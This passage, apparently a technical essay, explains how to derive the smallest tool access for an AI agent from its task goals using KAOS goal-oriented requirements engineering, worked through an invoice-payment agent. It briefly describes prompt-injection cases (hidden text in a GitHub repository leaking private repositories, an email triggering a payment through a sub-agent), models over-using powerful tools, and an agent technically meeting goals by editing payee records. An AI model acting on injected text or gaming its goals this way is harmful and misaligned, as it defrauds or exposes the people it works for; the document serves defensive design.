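# Deriving the Smallest Tool Access for an AI Agent from Its Task Goals

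## What an AI agent can be allowed to do, and what "smallest" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the program can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying a bill. Someone, usually the company that deploys the agent or the person who uses it, has to decide which tools it gets, which data it can read and what it may change. The problem is to find the smallest access that still lets the agent finish its task, because unnecessary access can let a single mistake do far more damage. One candidate method starts from a written account of what the task is for.

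### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how a host program turns that text into action. The program shows the model the definitions of the available tools, and the model writes a structured call that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The program then executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next call. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

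Most useful tools call an outside service, such as a mail provider or a bank, that requires a credential. The crudest kind is a static key, which works for anyone who has it. Many consumer services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version. The program sends the user to Google's login page, the user signs in and consents, and Google issues the program a temporary token. The token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions that each cover a fixed list of operations. The service rejects any call that the token's scopes don't cover.

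So the host program controls which tools the model can see, and the service controls which calls go through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls the first tool availability and the second authorization. Developers often fail to separate the two. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common agent frameworks, by default, treat showing the model a tool as permission to use it. Its audit of three software kits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) found that, by default, all three limit which tools the model gets but do not authorize each call, with its actual arguments, before executing it.

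How much access do agents get in practice? Usually a lot, and for a long time. When a user connects Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude, Zhu and colleagues note, the user approves a predefined set of permissions once and later calls run without further questions. People who build their own agents configure the permissions by hand, find it tedious, and often hand over everything. Companies do much the same: Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes enterprise agents that hold, from the day of their configuration, every tool their role might ever need. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists blanket access to every available tool among the common mistakes in its guidance. Even the Model Context Protocol specification, which tells programs to request only the scopes they need, has a generous fallback. Where the server does not indicate which scopes a request needs,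 the program requests every scope on the server's published list. (The specification intends that list to cover only basic functions. Whether it does is up to whoever runs the server.)

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site, through a classic access token with the broad "repo" scope. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. If the user only wants a summary of one repository's open issues, two read-only tools are enough, and the assistant needs them only in that repository.

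Some products restrain an agent by asking the user before each action. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure suggests that the prompts stop very few actions, though it doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine.

### Least privilege

The idea that a program should hold only the rights its job needs is much older than language models. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles in a 1974 article on Multics, an early multi-user computer system, then expanded the article into a tutorial with Michael Schroeder. That tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), sets out eight principles. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of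 privileges necessary to complete the job."

Their main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit after someone misuses a privilege. Two related principles are fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and justifying each permission, because people quickly notice a wrong refusal, while a wrong permission can go unnoticed for years. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at the design.

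"Accident or error" is the part that matters most for AI agents. An ordinary payroll program has the same few operations written into its code, so a permission those operations don't need mostly goes unused. An AI agent decides at run time what to do with its permissions, so it might use any spare one. Zhu and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks an agent to check her email and copy events into her calendar. The agent misreads the request and deletes sensitive messages, even though the job didn't require permission to delete anything.

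An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent reads. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which text in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented this, even if the model followed the hidden instructions. Narrow access is attractive because the limit holds whether or not the model behaves well. But the same token would be too narrow for later tasks. Fixing a failing build requires write access, and the task after that may involve a different repository.

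Evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests that a deployer can't give an agent every tool and trust it to choose the less powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven language models in situations where a less powerful tool was enough. Most of them still used a more powerful one at a noticeable rate, and they did so more often after the weaker tool had failed. The rates for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, which is decent but still a risk when the tool moves money.

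### An example: paying the invoices

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the following job. Each Friday, pay the approved supplier invoices that fall due within the next seven days, up to 5,000 euros each, and notify each supplier. The company has these tools on offer:

- an invoice database
- a bank interface, which covers balances, payments and payee records (the names and account numbers of the people the company pays)
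- email, both reading and sending
- a shared drive
- web search

Common practice would be to connect all the tools and leave them connected. The agent could then pay a stranger or email the contents of the shared drive to a competitor, although neither is part of the instruction.

Removing tools from the list is the coarsest way to limit what an agent can do. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a deployer can apply least privilege, and each is useful for the invoice job.

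The first is the tool inventory, the set of tools available to the model. The company might leave out web search. This is easy to do, but it doesn't limit how the agent can use the remaining tools, so an agent with an unrestricted payment tool can pay anyone.

The next level is the individual call, where the test is whether the current step requires the tool. An agent that is still looking up which invoices are due has no reason to make a payment. AgenTRIM, one of the systems in the review, uses this test to filter the tools again at each step.

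The next level is the arguments of a call, here the payee and the amount. The 5,000-euro limit belongs at this level, but OAuth does little to enforce it. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a scope covers the operator ("make a payment"), not the whole operation with its operands ("pay this supplier 1,200 euros"). The server treats every call within the scope alike, so a limit on amounts needs a separate check between the model and the bank. Progent, another system that Surapani and colleagues describe, makes this check by comparing each call's tool name and arguments with written rules.

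A deployer can also limit how much data a tool returns, because the agent cannot leak data it never receives. For example, the database might return only the approved invoices due this week, with irrelevant fields blanked out, instead of the company's full purchasing history.

The last level is delegation. Many agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions. A sub-agent that only drafts notices to suppliers doesn't need access to the bank. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent by default inherits the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools, except for some that the software filters out, and the developer can restrict it to fewer. Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen without such a restriction. A user authorizes an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests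 a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but drops the read-only limit. The payment goes through because the sub-agent holds a valid credential, and the bank cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

Narrowing each level separately can still allow harm, because some actions are harmful only in combination. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine alone, but doing one after the other is a leak.

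### What counts as smaller

Defining the "smallest" access requires a way to compare two candidates. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) gives definitions that work for any service that publishes which operations each permission covers.

A grant F is the set of permissions an agent holds for a task. Each permission s covers a set of operations, M(s). The footprint of the grant, A(F), is the union of M(s) over all permissions s in F, which is everything the agent could do with the grant, needed or not. A task T is a set of operations, and the grant is sufficient if its footprint contains all of them (T ⊆ A(F)). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

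For example, a mail service might have four operations (list, read, send, delete) and three permissions. The permission mail.read covers list and read, mail.send covers send, and mail.full covers all four. The task is to read a supplier's question and answer it, so T = {read, send}.

| Grant | Footprint | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mail.read | list, read | no | no |
| mail.read and mail.send | list, read, send | yes | yes |
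| mail.full | list, read, send, delete | yes | no |

Counting permissions would give the wrong answer, since mail.full is one permission and the better grant has two. Names are unreliable too. Zhu and colleagues found that in Google Calendar, "events.readonly" covers fewer operations than "events.owned.readonly", although the name suggests the reverse. Xu compares footprints because the footprint is what an attacker or a confused agent could use. Such comparisons are often needed. Xu counted 10,859 Google operations, 46% of those that need a scope, for which any one of two or more scopes is enough.

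The minimal grant in the table includes listing messages, which the task never does, because "minimal" means the smallest grant that the service's own permissions can express. If the mail service offered only mail.full, that would be the minimal grant, even though it allows deletion. Similarly, if the bank offers payments as a single permission, the minimal grant for the invoice job lets the agent pay anyone any amount, and only a check on the arguments can enforce the 5,000-euro limit. A task can also have several minimal grants, none of which contains another.

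### Where the list of needed operations comes from

All of these definitions take T, the set of operations, as given. The company has only a sentence about paying invoices on Fridays, and most of the work is deriving T from that sentence.

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with this kind of step. *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* (van Lamsweerde, 2007) describes it as eliciting the objectives of a planned system, turning them into specifications, assigning responsibility for those to humans, devices and software, and revising them over time. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001), a survey, defines a goal as an objective the system should achieve. The "system" includes the software and its surroundings, and an "agent" is any active part of it, whether a person, a device or a program. We call these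 "responsible agents" here to avoid confusion with AI agents. For example, the manager who approves invoices, the bank's software and the AI agent are all responsible agents, and the goal "suppliers receive their money on time" depends on all three. Van Lamsweerde calls a goal a requirement if it is assigned to a single responsible agent in the new software, and an assumption if it is assigned to a single one outside the software, such as the manager. The software cannot enforce an assumption.

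The company can decide what access the invoice agent gets in five broad ways. It can start from goals, splitting them until each is the responsibility of one agent, then listing what that agent must read and change. It can name the losses it will not accept and restrict whatever could lead to them. It can have software compute the access from the text of the task or from the agent's plan for it. It can run the job and check which permissions the job can do without. Or it can start the agent with very little access and add permissions for a limited time when the work needs them.

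## Deriving access from goals: what the agent must read and what it must change

The goal-based method starts with what should be true once the job is done and chooses the tools last. A tool stays on the list only if some goal would fail without it. None of the invoice agent's goals would fail without the shared drive, so the drive comes off the list. Asking whether the agent might need each tool would rule out very little, because the answer is nearly always yes. The invoice agent might need the drive, for example, if a supplier disputed a bill and someone had filed the contract there.

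Van Lamsweerde applies a similar test to requirements, counting a requirement as pertinent if some argument that the system meets its goals depends on it. Applying this test to permissions gives each one a written justification, which is the strongest reason to start from goals. An auditor can check the justification, and a company that drops a goal knows which permissions to remove. High-level goals also tend to change less than the tools used to meet them, so a company that switches banks should only have to redo the lower-level part of the derivation.

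Van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed a method for this called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", and used it on systems such as train controllers and ambulance dispatch. No published study seems to have tried it on an LLM agent's permissions, so the invoice job below is a worked example, not a test of the method.

### Writing the goals down

A KAOS goal describes a state of affairs ("payment ordered"), while an operation describes an action ("order the payment"). Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), classify goals by the behaviour they demand. With C for a current condition and T for a target, the main types are:

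- Achieve: C ⇒ ◊T. Whenever C holds, T must hold sooner or later.
- Maintain: C ⇒ T. Whenever C holds, T must hold too.
- Avoid: C ⇒ ¬T. Whenever C holds, T must not.

A Cease goal is an Achieve goal to end something. Maintain and Avoid goals can lapse when a new situation arises. Soft goals, such as "suppliers find us pleasant to deal with", have no clear-cut test for whether they are met. Analysts use them to choose between designs.

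The symbols come from temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. The invoice example needs only a few of them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A ⇒ B | in every state from now on, if A holds then B holds |
| ○P | P holds in the next state |
| •P | P held in the previous state |
| @P | P has just become true |
| ◊P | P holds now or at some later time |
| ◊≤d P | P holds within time d |

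Van Lamsweerde describes KAOS as a method in which formulas are optional. By default, the analyst works with diagrams and carefully worded sentences, and writes formulas only where a mistake would have serious consequences. For the invoice job, that probably means writing formulas for the payment goals and little else.

Analysts find goals by asking "how?" to identify the subgoals that would achieve a goal, and "why?" to identify the broader goal it serves. Asking "why?" can show that the agent doesn't need a particular tool. For example, if the agent is supposed to notify suppliers so that they can match each payment to a bill, the invoice number in the transfer's reference line might be enough, and the agent wouldn't need email.

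### Splitting a goal, and checking the split

KAOS splits each goal until each subgoal needs only one responsible agent. An AND-refinement replaces a goal with subgoals that together suffice for it. An OR-refinement records alternative sets of subgoals, such as notice by email or by reference line.

An AND-refinement comes with a proof obligation. Write Dom for the domain properties, the statements about the world that hold whatever the software does. In van Lamsweerde's definition, subgoals G1, ..., Gn correctly refine a goal G if three conditions hold:

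- Completeness: G1, ..., Gn and Dom together imply G.
- Consistency: G1, ..., Gn and Dom do not contradict each other.
- Minimality: if you leave out any one subgoal, the rest no longer imply G.

Minimality matters for access because each unnecessary subgoal adds unnecessary reads and writes. But first drafts usually fail because they are incomplete, as the one for the invoice job does.

Suppose the company's real goal is that every supplier has its money by the due date. The natural way to split this goal is at a milestone, the payment order. The agent orders the payment within a day of the Friday run, and the bank delivers the money within two days of the order. Both subgoals can hold while a supplier is still paid late. On Friday the 4th, the agent skips an invoice due on Saturday the 12th because it is eight days away and the agent looks only seven days ahead. The agent picks it up on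 Friday the 11th and may order the payment as late as the 12th, so the money may not arrive until the 14th. The company can have the agent look nine days ahead, or settle for the weaker goal that payments are ordered on schedule. The agent reads the same fields either way, so the example keeps the seven days.

Software can help find such gaps. Van Lamsweerde describes a train model in which the goal was for a train to reach the next block of track. The subgoals were that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that the train advances when it does. A checking tool produced a sequence of events in which the train moved back to the previous block. This exposed a missing subgoal, that the train must wait where it is until the signal changes. The tool only searches sequences up to a fixed length, so it can find gaps but can't prove that there are none. Alternatively, an analyst can use a catalogue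 of refinement patterns that its developers have already proved correct.

In the invoice job, the AI agent is responsible for ordering payment within a day. The bank is responsible for delivering the ordered money within two days, and the manager is responsible for approving only genuine invoices. The last two are assumptions that the agent's software can't enforce.

### When an agent can take on a goal

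It makes no sense to assign a goal to an agent that can't bring it about. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) makes this idea precise, and its definition links goals to access.

In this model, each responsible agent has an interface made up of two separate sets of variables, Mon for those it monitors and Ctrl for those it controls. Any number of agents can monitor a variable, but at most one can control it. The agent's behaviour is a transition system, which consists of the allowed starting values for its controlled variables and a rule that determines their allowed next values from the history of everything the agent has monitored and controlled so far.

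A goal G permits some histories of the system and rules out others. Call the permitted set HIST(G), and call the set of histories that an agent's transition system can produce RUN(ag). Then G is realizable by the agent if there is some transition system, built only from its own Mon and Ctrl, for which

RUN(ag) = HIST(G).

Letier and van Lamsweerde use a pump in a mine to explain why the runs must equal the permitted histories, rather than just be among them. The goal is that the pump switch is on whenever the water is high. A controller that can't measure the water could meet this goal by leaving the switch on forever. Every run would be permitted, but the controller would be far stricter than the goal, which allows the switch to be off when the water is low. The equality excludes this solution, so the controller counts as unable to realize the goal.

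The invoice agent can use the same trick. If it can't see which invoices the manager has approved, it can still avoid paying unapproved ones by paying none at all. Only the equality requires the agent to read the approval field.

Nobody could check every possible transition system by hand, so the paper also gives a theorem whose conditions an analyst can check on the formula. The theorem divides the variables in a goal into those the goal is meant to constrain, C, and the rest, M. An agent cannot realize the goal if and only if at least one of the following five conditions holds.

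| Cause | Condition | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | some variable in M is in neither Mon nor Ctrl | the agent can't see whether the manager approved the invoice |
| Lack of controllability | some variable in C is not in Ctrl | "the supplier's balance goes up": only the supplier's bank can do that |
| Reference to the future | the goal ties C to later values of M | "pay only invoices that nobody will dispute" |
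| External unachievability | some possible condition outside the agent's control makes the goal fail whatever the agent does | "the bank accepts every payment", when the company's account is empty |
| Unbounded achievement | the agent can put the goal off forever without ever breaking it | "every approved invoice gets paid eventually" |

Reference to the future includes requiring an agent to sense a change and react to it in the same instant. For this reason, the goal "doors are closed whenever the train is moving" is unrealizable for a train controller, even if it can sense movement and work the doors. The formula has to allow one step of delay.

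Letier's 2001 doctoral thesis gives the full proof, which in outline is simple. Any one of the conditions prevents the agent from achieving the goal. If none of them holds, the agent controls everything the goal constrains, can observe everything else in it, never needs to know the future, and never reaches a point where no next step satisfies the goal. The goal then amounts to a rule for choosing the next values from the past ones, which is a transition system.

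Only lack of monitorability and lack of controllability are about access. If the agent can't do its job because the goal has no deadline or depends on what happens next month, more permissions won't help, and the company has to rewrite the goal.

### How the tactics split a goal

For each cause, Letier and van Lamsweerde provide tactics, which are standard ways of splitting an unrealizable goal into pieces that some agent can realize. Their small example is an aircraft's reverse thrust, which slows the plane after landing. The goal is

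MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled.

The autopilot can't realize this, because it has no way to observe that the plane is moving on the runway. The tactic for this is to find something observable that stands in for the thing you care about, and to add an accuracy goal that ties the two together. Turning wheels are a sensible stand-in:

- WheelsTurning ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled
- MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning (an assumption about the world)

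The autopilot can't observe the wheels directly either, so the analyst applies the same tactic again:

- WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled (the autopilot)
- WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsPulseOn (a wheel sensor)

The autopilot now reads one signal and sets one variable, so it doesn't need a camera, a radar altimeter or the airport's ground map. But it relies on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the ground, which can be false when the plane aquaplanes on a wet runway. Anyone who limits what an agent reads in this way has to ask how the substitute signal could fail.

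The larger example, the London ambulance service, is closer to office work. When an urgent call comes in, an available ambulance within 11 minutes of the incident should be on its way in under 3 minutes. The dispatching software can't directly observe incidents or ambulances, and it can't drive the ambulances. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore introduce three things: an incident form, which a control assistant must fill in correctly; an allocation order, which the software issues and the ambulance crew carries out; and records of each ambulance's location and status, which someone or something else must keep accurate. The software reads the forms and records and writes the allocation orders. An AI agent likewise works only with records of suppliers and money.

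### From a goal to an interface

KAOS already contains most of the rule for access. In his 2003 tutorial *From System Goals to Software Architecture*, van Lamsweerde advises analysts to derive an agent's monitoring and control links from the exact wording of its goals. The agent monitors the variables in a goal's current condition and controls those in its target condition. He applies this to a meeting scheduler. One component's goal is that if someone has requested a meeting and a person is on its invitee list, a request for that person's time constraints goes out within a set number of days. The component therefore monitors meeting requests and invitee lists and controls the outgoing requests for constraints. It has no link to the participants' answers, which belong to another component's goal.

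*From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) applies the same approach to a safety system for a nuclear power plant. The system should inject coolant when the water pressure is low, except during a normal start-up or cool-down. It can't detect these phases itself, so the refinement adds two buttons, Block and Reset, that a human operator presses when they begin and end. The resulting system reads three inputs (water pressure, Block and Reset) and sets one output (the injection signal).

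None of these works claims that the interface is the smallest possible, or mentions least privilege. That step is an inference from the theorem, and it goes as follows. Fix the goals G1, ..., Gn that an agent is responsible for. Let C(Gi) be the variables that Gi constrains and M(Gi) the other variables that appear in it. Then the smallest interface is

Ctrl* = C(G1) ∪ ... ∪ C(Gn)

Mon* = (M(G1) ∪ ... ∪ M(Gn)) without the variables already in Ctrl*.

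Removing any variable from Ctrl* or Mon* makes some goal unrealizable, through lack of controllability or lack of monitorability respectively, so every interface that works must cover both sets. If none of the goals suffers from the three other causes of unrealizability, the theorem guarantees that an interface covering just these two sets is enough for each goal.

The argument assumes that the formulas contain no idle variables and that the goals are compatible with each other. If a goal's formula mentioned the weather but did not depend on it, the weather would still be put on the list. Compatibility matters because the theorem applies to each goal separately.

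### The invoice agent's list

To apply this, the company has to write its sentence about Fridays as goals. Let i be an invoice, and let Payable(i) be short for three conditions:

Approved(i) ∧ DueDate(i) ≤ Today + 7 days ∧ Amount(i) ≤ 5,000.

Order(i) is the payment order for invoice i. The order consists of an account number and an amount. Ordered(i) means that such an order exists. The AI agent is responsible for four goals.

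| Goal | Formula | Constrains | Also mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve: payment ordered | Friday ∧ Payable(i) ⇒ ◊≤1d Ordered(i) | Order | Approved, DueDate, Amount, today's date |
| Avoid: wrong invoice paid | @Ordered(i) ⇒ •Payable(i) | Order | Approved, DueDate, Amount, today's date |
| Maintain: order matches invoice | @Ordered(i) ∧ •(Account(i) = a ∧ Amount(i) = x) ⇒ Order(i) = (a, x) | Order | Account, Amount |
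| Achieve: supplier notified | @Ordered(i) ∧ Contact(i) = c ⇒ ◊≤1d Notified(i, c) | Notified | Order, Contact |

In words: on a Friday, the agent orders payment of every payable invoice within a day. It never orders payment of anything else. Each order goes to the supplier's account on file, for the amount on the invoice. The supplier then gets a notice at its contact address within a day. (A further Avoid goal should forbid notices to anyone else. It adds no new variables.)

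The formula settles what happens when the manager approves an invoice after its due date, which the original sentence left open. Read literally, "fall due within the next seven days" excludes that invoice, and the supplier never gets paid. The formula has no lower limit on the due date, so the agent pays late invoices too.

The rule gives the following list. The agent reads:

- the approval status
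- the due date
- the amount
- the supplier's account number, from the bank's payee records
- the supplier's contact address
- today's date

It writes payment orders and notices.

No goal mentions the web or the shared drive, so the agent gets access to neither. It can send email but not read it, which also keeps a stranger from giving it instructions through the inbox. It doesn't need the company's bank balance, so it can't see that either. It can read payee records and invoices but not change them, so it can't approve its own payments. Even then, it can't read most of each invoice record, including the free-text descriptions that suppliers write.

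The model assumes more memory than an AI agent may have. A transition system can use the whole history of the variables it controls, so in theory the invoice agent always has a record of the payments it has ordered. A language model that starts a fresh session each Friday has no such record. In practice, the agent also needs to read its past orders, or another program has to keep track of them. Otherwise, the agent may pay the same bill twice.

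### Why the deadline is there

"Within a day" may look like a detail, but the derivation fails without it. Suppose the first goal were

Friday ∧ Payable(i) ⇒ ◊Ordered(i).

An agent that has not paid a three-month-old invoice has not violated the goal of eventually paying it, since it might still pay later. No finite log could ever contain a violation. This kind of goal is called unbounded achievement. No set of permissions can fix this problem, so the goal has no smallest interface.

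Letier and van Lamsweerde list two tactics for a goal that must "eventually" be met: add a time limit, or replace "eventually" with "in the next state". The second would be far too strict for invoices. With a one-day limit, someone who reads the log on Sunday can tell whether the agent did its job.

### What the agent may do and what it must do

The interface names the things an agent reads and writes but not the circumstances in which it may write them. For that, KAOS turns each goal into conditions on operations. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (2002), separate what an operation is from what the goals demand of it. The domain precondition and postcondition only describe the change: before, no order exists, and afterwards, one does. The required conditions are rules, each linked to the goal behind it:

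- A required precondition is a permission. The agent may perform the operation only if the condition is true.
- A required trigger condition is an obligation. The agent must perform the operation once the condition becomes true, if the domain precondition holds.
- A required postcondition is an extra condition that must be true after every use of the operation.

The specification also lists the operation's outputs, and the operation can't change anything that isn't on that list.

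The paper supplies patterns that produce these conditions from a goal's formula. The one for a goal of the form C ⇒ ◊≤d T gives an operation that changes "not T" into "T". Its trigger is that C was true d − 1 time units ago and T has been false ever since, so the agent can wait until the last moment but no longer. If we count in hours, the invoice agent's main operation looks like this:

| OrderPayment(i) | Condition | Comes from |
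|---|---|---|
| Output | Order(i) only | |
| Domain precondition | no order for i exists | |
| Domain postcondition | an order for i exists | |
| Required precondition | i is payable | wrong invoice paid |
| Required trigger | 23 hours ago it was Friday and i was payable, and i has had no order since | payment ordered |
| Required postcondition | account and amount match the records | order matches invoice |

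Access control can only enforce part of this. A bank or a checking program can refuse a payment that violates the precondition, but it can't make the agent send a payment that is due. Someone still has to watch for bills the agent fails to pay.

KAOS also requires that whenever an operation's trigger and domain precondition hold, its required preconditions hold too. Otherwise the agent can be required to act and forbidden to act at the same time. This is easy to get wrong, as van Lamsweerde's example of an operation that opens train doors shows. The operation's trigger is that the train has just stopped, and one of its required preconditions is that the train is at a platform. These conditions break the rule if a train stops in a tunnel, unless a domain property rules out such stops.

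The invoice operation has the same defect. Suppose an invoice is payable on Friday morning and the manager withdraws approval that afternoon. On Saturday the trigger requires the agent to pay, but the precondition forbids it. Letier and van Lamsweerde trace such clashes to conflicts between goals and advise resolving those conflicts. The simplest fix here is for the invoice database to lock an invoice from when it becomes payable until the agent has ordered the payment, so nobody can change its amount or withdraw approval. This requires no extra access for the agent, but it adds an assumption about the database.

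### When the bank's permission is too broad

The derivation identifies variables and operations, but services grant access through permissions, which can be broader. Suppose the bank has a single "payments" permission that lets its holder create orders, cancel orders, add payees and edit payees. The agent only needs to create orders, but the smallest grant that allows this is the whole permission.

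Besides adding risk, the spare operations can undermine the agent's goals. The agent was supposed to monitor account numbers, which the finance department controls, but now it can change them too. It could replace a supplier's account number with a stranger's, pay "the account on file", and still technically meet the goal that orders match the records. It could also create an order at noon, cancel it at one, and still meet the first goal, which only requires that an order exist at some point during the day.

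A wrapper tool is a small, ordinary program that stands between the agent and the service. The company could write one called pay_invoice, which holds the bank credential so that the agent has none, and takes the invoice number as its only argument. The tool looks up the invoice, checks that it is payable and has no order yet, finds the account number and creates the order.

| | Bank's "payments" permission | pay_invoice wrapper |
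|---|---|---|
| Pay an account of the agent's choosing | yes | no |
| Pay more than 5,000 euros | yes | no |
| Pay an unapproved invoice | yes | no |
| Edit payee records | yes | no |
| Pay the same invoice twice | yes | no |

The wrapper accepts only an invoice number from the agent and looks up everything else itself. A confused or hijacked agent can therefore at worst pay a bill that the company already owes, perhaps a few days early. If the wrapper instead accepted an amount and an account number from the agent and passed them on, it would add very little protection.

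In KAOS terms, the wrapper is a new responsible agent that takes over "wrong invoice paid" and "order matches invoice", and the AI agent keeps the other two goals. Applying the rule again shortens the AI agent's list, because neither of its remaining goals mentions the account number. The meeting scheduler in *From System Goals to Software Architecture* restricts reads in a similar way. Under a security goal, ordinary participants must not learn each other's time constraints, so van Lamsweerde inserts a filter that removes these constraints from the data before it reaches the component that sends out notices.

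The company could likewise add a second wrapper that returns only the numbers of payable invoices and their contact addresses, so the agent wouldn't need to see dates, amounts or approvals. A scheduled script could then do the whole job, and a reader may fairly ask why the task needs a language model. The derivation works so well here because the task is nearly a script already.

Someone has to write each wrapper and keep it working when the bank changes its interface. The broad credential also still exists, and a bug in the wrapper could allow misuse of any access it grants. Wrappers are usually still worth using, because a short program that runs the same few steps every time is much easier to check than a language model.

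### What the result is relative to

The smallest interface depends on the set of goals, and there are usually several sets to choose from. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out in the nuclear example that other refinements and assignments lead to other interfaces. If the company notifies suppliers through the reference line of the transfer, the agent does not need email. It also does not need email if a clerk sends the notices, but the clerk then has more work. The 2002 tactics generate such alternatives but, as Letier and van Lamsweerde acknowledge, do not help an analyst choose among them. The order in which the analyst applies the tactics seems to matter less. Letier and van Lamsweerde often switched the order while working on the ambulance system and on BART, the San Francisco area's rail network, and ended up with the same requirements.

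The wording of a goal also affects what the agent must read. If the goal is "payment ordered", the agent does not need the bank balance, because it can place an order whatever is in the account. If the goal is "payment accepted", the agent cannot achieve it when the account is empty. The standard fix is to add an exception for that case, and the agent must then read the balance to know when the exception applies. The choice of variables also affects access. If the analyst treats an invoice record as one variable instead of a dozen fields, the agent gets access to the whole record, including free text, and that access still counts as minimal under the rule.

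The list is short partly because it depends on assumptions about other parties: the manager approves only genuine invoices, the database locks them, and the payee records are correct. If the company doubts the manager's diligence, it may want the agent to compare each invoice with the original purchase order. The purchase orders are on the shared drive, so the drive would have to go back on the list. Looking for ways the assumptions could fail is a separate step of the method, and it can lengthen or shorten the list.

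The derived access reflects only the goals that someone identified. Van Lamsweerde makes the same point about requirements, which are complete and pertinent only relative to the goals and domain properties that the analysts have identified. Forgetting an Avoid goal is worse than forgetting an Achieve goal, because an agent that lacks access it needs gets stuck and somebody notices, whereas a missing Avoid goal lets the agent do things that no one meant to allow.

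The evidence that the method is practical comes mostly from its developers. Letier and van Lamsweerde report that the tactics let them build fairly large goal models significantly faster than before, but they give no measurements, and they say the work still takes much creative thinking and domain knowledge. Their experience with the operation patterns was limited at the time, though a consulting company had used the related refinement patterns in more than 15 industrial projects. The theorem doesn't depend on this evidence, but it shows only that some program with the derived interface could keep the goals. Whether a language model with that interface would keep them has to be tested.

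## How planning for obstacles changes the access list

The invoice agent's short list works only if everyone else in the model does their job. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal in this way. Software built from them fails when a person, device or program does something unexpected. Their remedy is obstacle analysis, in which the analyst looks for conditions that would make each goal fail and decides how to handle each condition. They recommend doing this before anyone designs the software, because the company can still move a job between the software and a person, which changes who needs access to what.

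### What counts as an obstacle

Take a goal G and, as before, the domain properties Dom. A condition O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

- Obstruction: O and Dom together imply that G fails.
- Domain consistency: O does not contradict Dom, so it can really happen.

The consistency condition rules out imaginary problems. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a machine is running and its pressure is too low. If the machine can never be starting up and running at once, then an alarm that stays silent when pressure is low during start-up is no obstacle to this goal, and the alarm software doesn't need an extra sensor to handle it.

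The definition of an obstacle covers both accidents and attacks. Safety hazards are obstacles to safety goals, and security threats, such as a prompt injection that leads to a wrong payment, are obstacles to security goals.

How does an analyst know when to stop looking? A set of obstacles O1, ..., On is domain-complete for G if

¬O1, ..., ¬On and Dom together imply G.

A list of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them happens. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an autopilot that relies on the wheels turning whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Three things could break that assumption: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. This list is complete only if the engineers also know that wheels always turn on a moving plane when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Otherwise, there could be a fourth cause.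 Completeness therefore depends on what the analysts know about the domain, and they know least about open-ended work.

To look for gaps, the analyst writes down one more candidate obstacle, "the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles has happened", and checks whether the domain properties rule it out. If they don't, the analyst looks for what could cause it.

### Finding obstacles by working backwards

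Van Lamsweerde and Letier derive obstacles by negating a goal and then reasoning backwards through the domain properties, which they call regression. For a goal of the form C ⇒ ◊T, the simplified procedure is:

1. Negate the goal: at some point C holds, and T never follows.
2. Find a condition N that is necessary for T (T ⇒ N).
3. Replace "T never holds" with "N never holds". The result is a candidate obstacle.
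4. Repeat with conditions that are necessary for N, if a finer obstacle would be useful.

In the invoice job, for example, the bank is responsible for getting the money to the supplier within two days of the order. Received(i) means that the supplier has the money for invoice i, and □≤d P means that P holds from now until time d has passed.

| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| Goal | @Ordered(i) ⇒ ◊≤2d Received(i) |
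| Negated goal | ◊(@Ordered(i) ∧ □≤2d ¬Received(i)) |
| Domain property | Received(i) ⇒ OwnAccount(i) |
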